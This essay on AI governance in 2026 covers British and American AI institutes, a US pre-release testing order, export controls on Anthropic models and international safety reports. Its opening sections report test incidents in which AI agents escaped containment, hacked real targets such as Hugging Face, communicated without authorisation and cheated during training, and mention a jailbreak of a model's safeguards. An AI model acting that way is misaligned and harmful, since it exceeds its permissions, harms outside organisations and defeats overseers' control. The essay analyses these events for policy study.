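Some observers thought the incidents showed little new. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the British incident "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had given hacking agents open internet access and switched off the filters that would normally stop them. Semafor's *Anthropic OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* similarly said that the agents were taking a hacking test and so were doing what the testers had asked, but still called the result alarming. Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

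Willison was writing about one badly contained test and made no claim about catastrophic risk. But a sceptic could use the same facts to argue that the incidents are a reason to secure test environments and provide very little evidence about whether humanity could lose control of AI. The agents had orders to attack something, and in many cases they believed, or may have believed, that their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and attacks on real organisations were rare in its tests, at about one run in 23,500. On this view, a catastrophe would require AI systems to keep going when their operators tried to shut them down, and none of these agents is known to have done that. In the British incident, an agent did persist after an outsider publicly objected to its code, but the outsider had no power to stop it, and the institute ended the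 runs within an hour of its own alert.

This argument is strongest for Anthropic's incidents, where the testers had given Claude false information about where it was. It is weaker for the British incident. Some of the institute's tasks contained errors that made them seem impossible to solve without breaking the rules, but agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

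A badly configured test is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's incident than for the others. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another, and they got around both restrictions. The company also found that unauthorised communication and some kinds of cheating had become more common while it was training one of the models, so the test's configuration can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

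The artificial conditions are also less reassuring than they seem. Although the public can't use these models with their safeguards off, developers run their most capable models internally with fewer safeguards, and those models would matter most in a loss of control. The British institute claimed only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and acknowledged that it couldn't say how likely it was elsewhere.

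That seems about right. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes break rules to finish a task, and that their operators may be slow to notice. But we can't infer much from them about the probability of a catastrophe, because they don't show what would happen if an agent had strong reasons to avoid being stopped. Among newer models, Anthropic's latest stopped by itself, but GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessors.

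### The letter of 29 November and Burnham's response

The UK institute's directors made a different argument, about the use of AI to build AI, at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Companies were increasingly using their models to develop the next ones, and in the directors' view the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months".

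The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as believing that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

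If AI agents do most of the work on the next model and it takes three months to build instead of a year, people have a quarter of the time to test each model and find out whether its safeguards work. That would be true even if no agent had ever attacked anyone, so a sceptic who dismisses the summer's incidents still has to answer the letter's argument. They might say that AI research will prove hard to automate or that safety work will speed up as well.

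The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the date on the letter, explained that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The directors included some evidence from tests. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they gave the institute's figures on how fast models were improving at hacking. A German blog's summary, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), also lists the Hugging Face attack among their examples.

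Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he answered questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records his remarks under the heading "We need to draw a line in the sand". He told the MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an AI safety agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact, and offered other countries the institute's expertise.

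The measures Burnham described were much firmer on cyberattacks than on loss of control. A cyber security bill will make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and will increase fines for those with lax security. On loss of control, he asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models, but he did not announce any requirement that they accept. The latest Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government did not say how much would go to the institute or to work on loss of control.

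A cyberattack had also just hit the Department for Work and Pensions and forced some of its services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. If they had, the attack was an example of misuse, the kind of threat Kyle had emphasised in 2025. The attack probably made MPs more willing to listen to a warning about AI, but it was not evidence that AI was escaping human control.

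### How the United States responded

None of the US institute's founding documents, its 2024 national security taskforce or Lutnick's 2025 mandate listed loss of control as a subject. Some of the institute's work could still have covered parts of the problem. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI concerned "safety risks" in general, and in July 2025 the White House supported research on how to control AI systems. The US had no equivalent of the British heading from 2023, so it is hard to establish whether loss of control was ever on the official US agenda.

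The White House's first public response to the OpenAI incident was that it was monitoring the matter, as Revell (2026) reported on 23 July in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The same day, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Trumps teknologirådgiver er blevet orienteret om AI-agents hacking* (2026) that Trump's top technology adviser had been briefed on the incident, and that American politicians had proposed a law to let the authorities halt AI models.

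In early August the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The timing doesn't show that the incidents prompted it, since officials must have started drafting it earlier. The incidents were alarming because agents had chosen real targets that nobody had given them. A test of skill alone would not reveal that tendency, because a weak hacking model might attack without permission more often than a very good one.

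The administration may have done more in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that officials were developing with companies, and reported that lawmakers had attacked the government's "ad-hoc" strategy. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* reported that politicians from both parties had criticised the limited response. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the OpenAI incident had exposed deep flaws in the companies' security and in government oversight of AI.

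The US institute is not known to have made a public statement about the incidents. It may still have worked on them, but the public probably wouldn't know, because the institute had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Britain differed partly because the UK institute had an incident of its own to explain. But the British government also published its experts' warning about loss of control and acted on it openly. The American government made its decisions about the same companies largely in private, and the ones it announced were about hacking.

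### Did events bring the subject back?

The UK institute was already doing a lot of work on loss of control before July 2026. The alignment grants, the control team and the warning about oversight all came before the incidents became public, so the incidents did not bring the subject back onto the British agenda. It had never left the institute's work and had only partly faded from ministers' statements.

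Political attention did return, but more slowly than might be expected from the incidents alone. Shortly before Burnham took office in July, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was "not a priority" for Burnham. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute made their disclosures within weeks, but when MPs asked in September about the dangers of AI, Burnham spoke of "risks to national security", the language of the security framing.

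Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) also complained, in a letter of 7 September, that a request to meet the institute, first made in July, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Burnham later told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since July.

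The announcements about human control came at the end of November, four months after the incidents. By then the institute had briefed Burnham on AI that builds AI, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and attackers had disrupted a government department. The incidents led directly to changes in how the institute runs its tests, but they were at most one of several causes of the change in Burnham's priorities.

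The order of events is still unusual, because in November 2026 the scientists' warning came first and the prime minister acted on it the next day. In February 2025 a minister had announced new priorities before the strongest evidence on hacking appeared. The November decision is one of the clearer cases of a political response to evidence, but the warning came from the institute itself, which gains influence when a prime minister takes it seriously. Part of the evidence also came from companies with their own reasons to talk about how powerful their models are.

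Burnham's announcements on 30 November also gave the institute no power to inspect models that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI incident had exposed this gap. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a test before release would not have covered it.

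## Who decides what the US institute tests and publishes?

In 2026 the Trump administration moved from light oversight of AI companies to testing their most capable models before release, mainly for hacking ability. The US institute gained little authority from the change. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models the government should see early, and some of the institute's officials now report informally to the White House. The institute also stopped publishing its evaluations that summer. No official is known to have said who decided this or why.

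### The June order

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. By May officials had drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with such a model before other organisations received it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump signed a different version on 2 June. It cut the limit to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a Washington lobbying firm.

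The signed text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary procedure. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer lets the government use the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers find them. Public release comes after that, and the order sets no time limit for it.

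Trump asked the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design this procedure within 60 days. They had to consult NIST through the commerce secretary, but the order does not mention the NIST institute that already tested models under agreements with their developers.

The threshold is also narrower than the institute's own mandate. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide whether a model is covered. A model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, but was poor at hacking, would not be covered. In June 2025 Lutnick named biological and chemical risks alongside cyber ones, and the institute can still test for them. But the 2026 procedure for early access doesn't depend on the results of those tests.

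New evidence explains the focus on hacking fairly well. The Mythos announcement came before that focus, and the UK institute's tests that month supported the announcement's claims. The evidence doesn't explain why the benchmark had to be classified or why the NSA should run it.

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Even so, six days after the signing, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The administration used that kind of discretion within the week, though under different powers.

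### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, a more restricted counterpart. He told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use them. The letter was of a kind that applies export controls, which normally restrict goods and technology going abroad, to a single company. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the step unprecedented.

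The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models already available could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't judge between these accounts. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the danger was real but switching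 off Fable 5 did little to reduce it.

The decision was also made quickly and by few people. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed it or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The institute belongs to the same department and had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but is not known to have had any part in the decision.

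Two weeks later, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic announced late on 30 June that the controls had been lifted, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes its promise of "pre-release access to models and safeguards for evaluation". The June order had made such access voluntary, but Anthropic promised it while trying to get its main product back.

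### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, it released the model to only a small group of partners. The company said it was acting at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI accepted the arrangement, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not believe it should become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

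The same day that OpenAI announced its limited release, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the new arrangements a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion. He wrote the center's August analysis and wrote about the subject again in October for Lawfare, which covers law and national security. The center argues that no single step created a licensing system but that together the steps amount to one. A company that sees a rival lose its main product for nineteen days will treat the next request as an order.

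"Licensing" is literally correct for Anthropic in June, because Lutnick's letter required a licence. For OpenAI it is a reasonable inference. OpenAI may have cooperated because of what had happened to Anthropic, because it thought a cautious launch was sensible, or to stay on good terms with the government. The word also suggests a more orderly process than there was. A licensing agency usually has published criteria, a deadline for its decisions and a way to appeal, and none of these is known to exist here.

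Conner also concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries that a president could use the same power to help friends and punish enemies. For example, the government could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, though nobody has reported anything like that.

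### The unpublished framework

According to the White House, the agencies finished designing the voluntary procedure on 1 August, the deadline in the June order (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), but the news came out over the following days. A White House official told Stanciuc that talks on the next steps were under way.

The government has described the framework only in general terms, but it did say that open models were outside it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models. Excluding open models makes practical sense, because a voluntary agreement needs a developer willing to cooperate. But the UK institute had just estimated that open models were only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier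 in hacking, so holding back a closed American model may not give defenders much more time than that.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked in August for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. It sued four government offices on 1 September to get an answer. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not say which models it covered.

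The time limit is unclear too. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that the GPT-5.6 case didn't settle when the 30 days start, on what grounds officials can extend them, or what happens when they run out. It proposes letting developers release a model if the government hasn't finished its review in time. Without such a rule, a slow review blocks the release as a refusal would, but no official has to justify it.

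### Two directors, no reports and $10 million

The institute lost two directors while other agencies were designing this procedure. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired them within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, lasted three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

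Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to a department official, everyone had understood from the start that Fall's job was temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

The institute stopped publishing at about the same time. It published its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and by August members of Congress were asking why its reports had suddenly stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

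Several things could explain why the institute stopped publishing. The new framework might require confidentiality, the departures might have left too few people to write reports, or somebody in the administration might have ordered the halt. Confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's public evaluations were mostly of Chinese open models, which the framework doesn't cover, so it could have kept publishing those. Its staff may have been too busy testing American models for the framework, which would mean that the institute was doing more work than before while publishing less of it.

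Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate policy across the government.

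ABC News reported in November that two former officials had described the arrangement as informal, which makes it harder to see who is responsible. The institute is formally still part of the Commerce Department, and its acting head runs NIST, but its senior staff may answer to people elsewhere.

Another weakness is the institute's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress provided "up to" $10 million for 2026, the same sum as in 2024, although the institute had since taken on the assessment of Chinese models and a part in the new framework. It is notable that OpenAI, a company the institute tests, asked policymakers to give it more money and support, though OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer dealing with the institute, whose staff it has worked with since 2024.

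### A second new name

On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language. According to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), it covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition. The deadline was 28 November, and no definition is known to have been published.

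Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, but Trump uses it for existing AI. On 4 December he called it "a much more accurate term" and added, "Sometimes it might be too super." Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the Pentagon has adopted the new term, though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

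The institute had its new name within two weeks of the order. Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by 12 October, but the exact date of the change is hard to establish because neither the Commerce Department nor NIST is known to have announced it. Replacing only "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new name also adds "Advancing" and puts innovation before standards. These changes could hint at the institute's priorities, or they could have been made to keep the abbreviation almost the same, with CAISI becoming CAISSI.

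The institute's second renaming is not known to have changed its mandate. At the first renaming, in June 2025, Lutnick issued a statement listing six tasks, which people could compare with the institute's earlier work. No similar statement accompanied the second, and the institute's web page still lists voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. The important changes of 2026 were in who makes the decisions, and they happened separately from the renaming. Trump gave the NSA the decision about covered models four months before the renaming, and the plan to move the three officials resulted from trouble between the White House and the Commerce Department.

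The companies' role also changed that day. Technology executives at a White House summit signed a separate accord, Compton reported. It appears to be the voluntary safety pact in which Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing". The administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies comply.

### What DualChem made public

Some of the institute's work still reaches the public through a partner. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the institute. The two had signed a research agreement in February 2025, before Lutnick renamed the institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to begin with.

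DualChem's questions are deliberately ambiguous. They are about procedures that a chemist could use for a good or a bad material, whereas earlier tests consisted mostly of requests for something openly harmful, such as a recipe for a weapon. DualChem's subjects include designing and synthesising molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

Scale put the questions to about 30 models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous. The researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected this.

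This is useful because so little had been published about chemical misuse. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, described the aim as studying how much uplift a novice could get. But like many of the earlier tests, this one reports scores for models and doesn't compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. A model that answers a third of the questions wrongly might even mislead a beginner.

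In its own reports, the institute named a model, compared it with others and drew conclusions. With DualChem, Scale released the results, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government would have to do the analysis and make the decisions. The institute has not published any conclusions about the 30 models. Scale hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in the success of this one.

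### Secrecy and independence

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. Fenkell said that models learn from widely available tests, so a published set of questions soon stops measuring anything. Some questions also depend on classified knowledge about weapons, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions.

These reasons apply much more to a test's contents than to its results. The UK institute doesn't publish its dangerous test questions, but it still publishes results for named models. The US institute did much the same until July. The reasons apply even less to the criteria for restricting a model, because a company can't train its model to cheat on a time limit for reviews.

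The case for White House leadership is mostly practical. In June, one part of the Commerce Department withdrew a company's model, which another part had an agreement to test. Someone has to settle such conflicts, and an institute with $10 million and no permanent director is poorly placed to do it. Supporters of the move also think being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money.

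Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but that isn't very reassuring, because an arrangement that keeps findings secret would also hide their suppression. The administration could also exaggerate findings against a company it dislikes, such as Anthropic, with which it has been in a legal fight since the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk early in the year. Independent testers would guard against such exaggeration while still protecting the public from any danger the company poses.

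Proposals for more independence differ over where to find it:

- Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges the models, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. It wants research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards, and NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.
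- The Atlantic Council would make the institute the lead evaluator. Export officials could restrict a model only after a written finding from the institute, Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

The first proposal would be easier to carry out, because the research centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on the Defense Department for contracts, so they would be more independent of industry than of the government.

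The second option would give the institute real influence and let Congress see its reasons. But the Atlantic Council admits that companies, which now show the institute their models voluntarily, may show less if what they show can lead to a shutdown. The council responds that the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. The institute would then need another way to learn about unreleased models, and it has no legal power to demand access to them.

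### The House bill

Congress could settle part of this. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, to put the institute into law. A law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename or reorganise the institute without asking Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025.

The bill would give the institute a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present sum. Obernolte himself called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the institute would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. The Federation of American Scientists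 had estimated that a much larger institute would need $67 million to $155 million. Obernolte's figure is within that range, while the bill's $20 million is less than a third of the minimum. The bill would only permit this spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

The unanimous vote suggests that both parties want the institute to exist, which supports Carson's 2025 remark about bipartisan support, but it doesn't show that they agree on its independence. The committee voted before Fall resigned, the reports stopped and the plan to move staff to the White House became known. A bill written for the institute as it was in early June may not address any of these problems, and the House is not known to have passed it.

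The committee also approved a bill on measuring the energy and water that data centres use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she proposed studying the effects on nearby communities. So the committee could still approve measuring a harm that wasn't framed as a security risk, but there was less room to study who suffers from it.

### What outsiders can no longer check

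Until July 2026, anyone could follow the institute's priorities by reading its evaluations. For example, later evaluations left out the test for Chinese Communist Party narratives. The table gives the last public evidence on each subject.

| Subject | Last public evidence from the institute's work | What outsiders can't tell now |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by Chinese models | Joint test of Kimi K3, July 2026 | Whether newer models are catching up |
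| Hacking by American models | Comparison scores in the same test | Where the NSA's threshold is, and which models have crossed it |
| Biological misuse | Safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Whether the institute tests how much a model really helps |
| Chemical misuse | DualChem, October 2026, published by Scale | What the institute concluded from it |
| Party narratives | Test of Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Whether the institute stopped testing or stopped reporting |
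| Loss of control | No separate evaluation known | Whether it tests for this at all |

The gap makes the competing explanations harder to test for the US institute than for the UK one, because the public would see the same thing whether the staff had specialised in hacking or had dropped biology because nobody at the White House asked about it. Specialising might be a sensible response to Mythos, but dropping biology for that reason would be much more worrying.

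The UK institute is a partial substitute, because it tests many of the same models and still publishes results. But Conner leaves open whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework can't have stopped all sharing, since the UK institute reported on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, after the model's release. It is less certain whether British testers can still see American models before release, and the answer depends partly on a document the White House won't publish.

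## Did diplomacy shape the international assessments?

Diplomacy shaped which subjects the two international assessments of AI cover, but there is little evidence that it changed their findings. Bengio's International AI Safety Report left some subjects to a new United Nations (UN) panel, and UN member states barred that panel from assessing military AI before it had any members. The United States did not back the 2026 edition of Bengio's report and voted against the UN panel.

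### The summits from Seoul to New Delhi

The summit after Bletchley, in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its title and was called the AI Seoul Summit. The leaders' declaration was about "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, which made safety one of three aims. But on 21 May a group of governments at Seoul also signed a statement of intent to cooperate on "AI safety science", and the Australian government describes the later network of AI institutes as building on it.

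The Paris summit of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and its declaration promoted "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Safety was now one of many qualities it listed for AI, along with openness and transparency. The United States and Britain both refused to sign, but for different reasons. Vance dismissed worries about safety in his speech there, while Britain objected partly because the declaration didn't address national security enough. Although Kyle renamed the UK institute days later, the two refusals don't show that the American and British governments agreed about safety.

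India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported on US opposition to global AI rules at the summit and quoted Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, as saying that there was "huge consensus" on the declaration and that he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it. A host who wants that many signatures has a reason to leave out of the declaration anything a large country might reject, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of agreement about safety.

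The summits clearly influenced when Bengio's group published. The report's first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit. PR Newswire announced the second two weeks before the New Delhi summit, describing it as informing the discussions there. The hosts' themes had much less effect on the contents. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to computing power and data. Yet that edition dropped the section closest to his concern, which covered the gap between countries in AI research.

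### Who controls Bengio's text

No government can veto the International AI Safety Report, because its writers control the content. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and the advisory panel of country nominees, who give "technical feedback only". The writers decide which comments to use.

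Britain has more ways to influence the text than other countries. It commissioned the series, the Crown owns the 2026 edition, and nine of the fourteen people listed in the secretariat work at the UK institute. The other five are at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio advises. The secretariat's official job is operational support, but people who organise a review can affect it through deadlines or how they pass on comments, without leaving any trace in the final text.

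The dates only weakly support the idea that the UK institute, having moved away from bias itself, encouraged the report's writers to do the same. Bengio's first full edition still covered bias at length three months after the institute had left it off its priorities, even though Britain was already providing the secretariat. If the institute did pass on its priorities, it took more than a year to have any effect.

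### Whether the United States backed the 2026 edition

The US government did not support the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, the report's chair, and his colleagues write on his website that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, and the United States is not among them. The 2025 edition had named the US Commerce Department.

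When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The US government has given no known reason. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have objected to international commitments in general more than to anything in the text.

American scientists and companies still took part in the report. Its writers included researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and OpenAI was among the companies that reviewed drafts. The missing US signature therefore weakened the report's political support more than its expertise.

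The timing raises the possibility that Bengio's group narrowed its list of risks to keep American support. Advisers planned the 2026 edition between February and July 2025, and in July the White House asked NIST to remove climate change and diversity from its risk framework. The edition then left out bias and the environment. But no published document connects these events, and the group also dropped market concentration and copyright, which were unrelated to the White House's request. The edition did not win American support, even with the shorter list.

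One recorded diplomatic reason for the narrower scope is that Bengio wanted to complement the UN panel. Governments had agreed to create that panel in September 2024, before the planning began, so the explanation fits the dates. The UN members' decision therefore affected which risks the report listed, although the UN doesn't control the report and Bengio's group chose how to respond.

### How the UN chose its panel

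The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (26 August 2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call for candidates and recommend a list, balanced by region and gender, for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

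More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Particle News' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. When it appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but suspected that the Russian nominee had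 a conflict of interest. Newsday reported that America's allies voted in favour.

Two of the panel's 40 members are from the United States, the same number as from China or Germany, even though the US government voted against them. Bengio's advisory panel, by contrast, has no American nominee.

### How the panel lost military AI

Diplomats narrowed what the scientists could study over successive drafts of the UN resolution. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In the third draft, dated 24 June 2025, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth draft, dated 17 July, limited "the activities of the Panel" to the non-military domain, and the General Assembly adopted that wording in August.

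The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted the limit in its preliminary report and followed it, leaving out autonomous weapons and all other military uses of AI. The panel also treated chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate where the military is involved, so it can examine only non-military cases, such as a terrorist using AI to make a toxin.

This is the best documented case of diplomacy shaping either assessment, because readers can trace the wording from draft to resolution to report. The drafts don't show which government asked for the change. The effect on biological risk is probably small, since most published tests are about beginners. The loss is greater for military AI in general, which Khlaaf had wanted independent evaluators to examine properly.

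### Which risks the panel puts first

In the summary of its July 2026 report, the panel starts with harms that are already happening. It first describes sexual images of children made with AI and deepfake sexual violence, then chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs, which it links to severe mental health incidents and some deaths. After covering misleading content and cyberattacks, the panel turns to possible future "catastrophic outcomes", such as AI that helps novices do serious damage or AI that people can't reliably control.

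The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may take the dangers listed later more seriously than their order suggests. The web page introducing its *Preliminary Report* describes the central warning as safeguards failing to keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

Bengio's 2026 edition also starts with criminal content, so the two texts differ more in what they include than in what they put first.

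| Subject | Bengio's edition, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of AI-generated content | Own section | First examples of harm in the summary |
| Manipulation | Own section | One of eight main findings |
| Cyberattacks | Own section | Part of the security chapter |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Mostly a gap in the evidence, with military use excluded |
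| Reliability | Own section | Spread over several chapters |
| Loss of control | Own section | Under AI agents and under security |
| Jobs | Own section | Part of the economics chapter |
| Human autonomy | Own section | Part of a chapter with culture and child safety |
| Bias and privacy | No section | Short passages, mainly under human rights |
| Environment | No section | Short passage in the security chapter |
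| Market concentration | No section | One of eight main findings |
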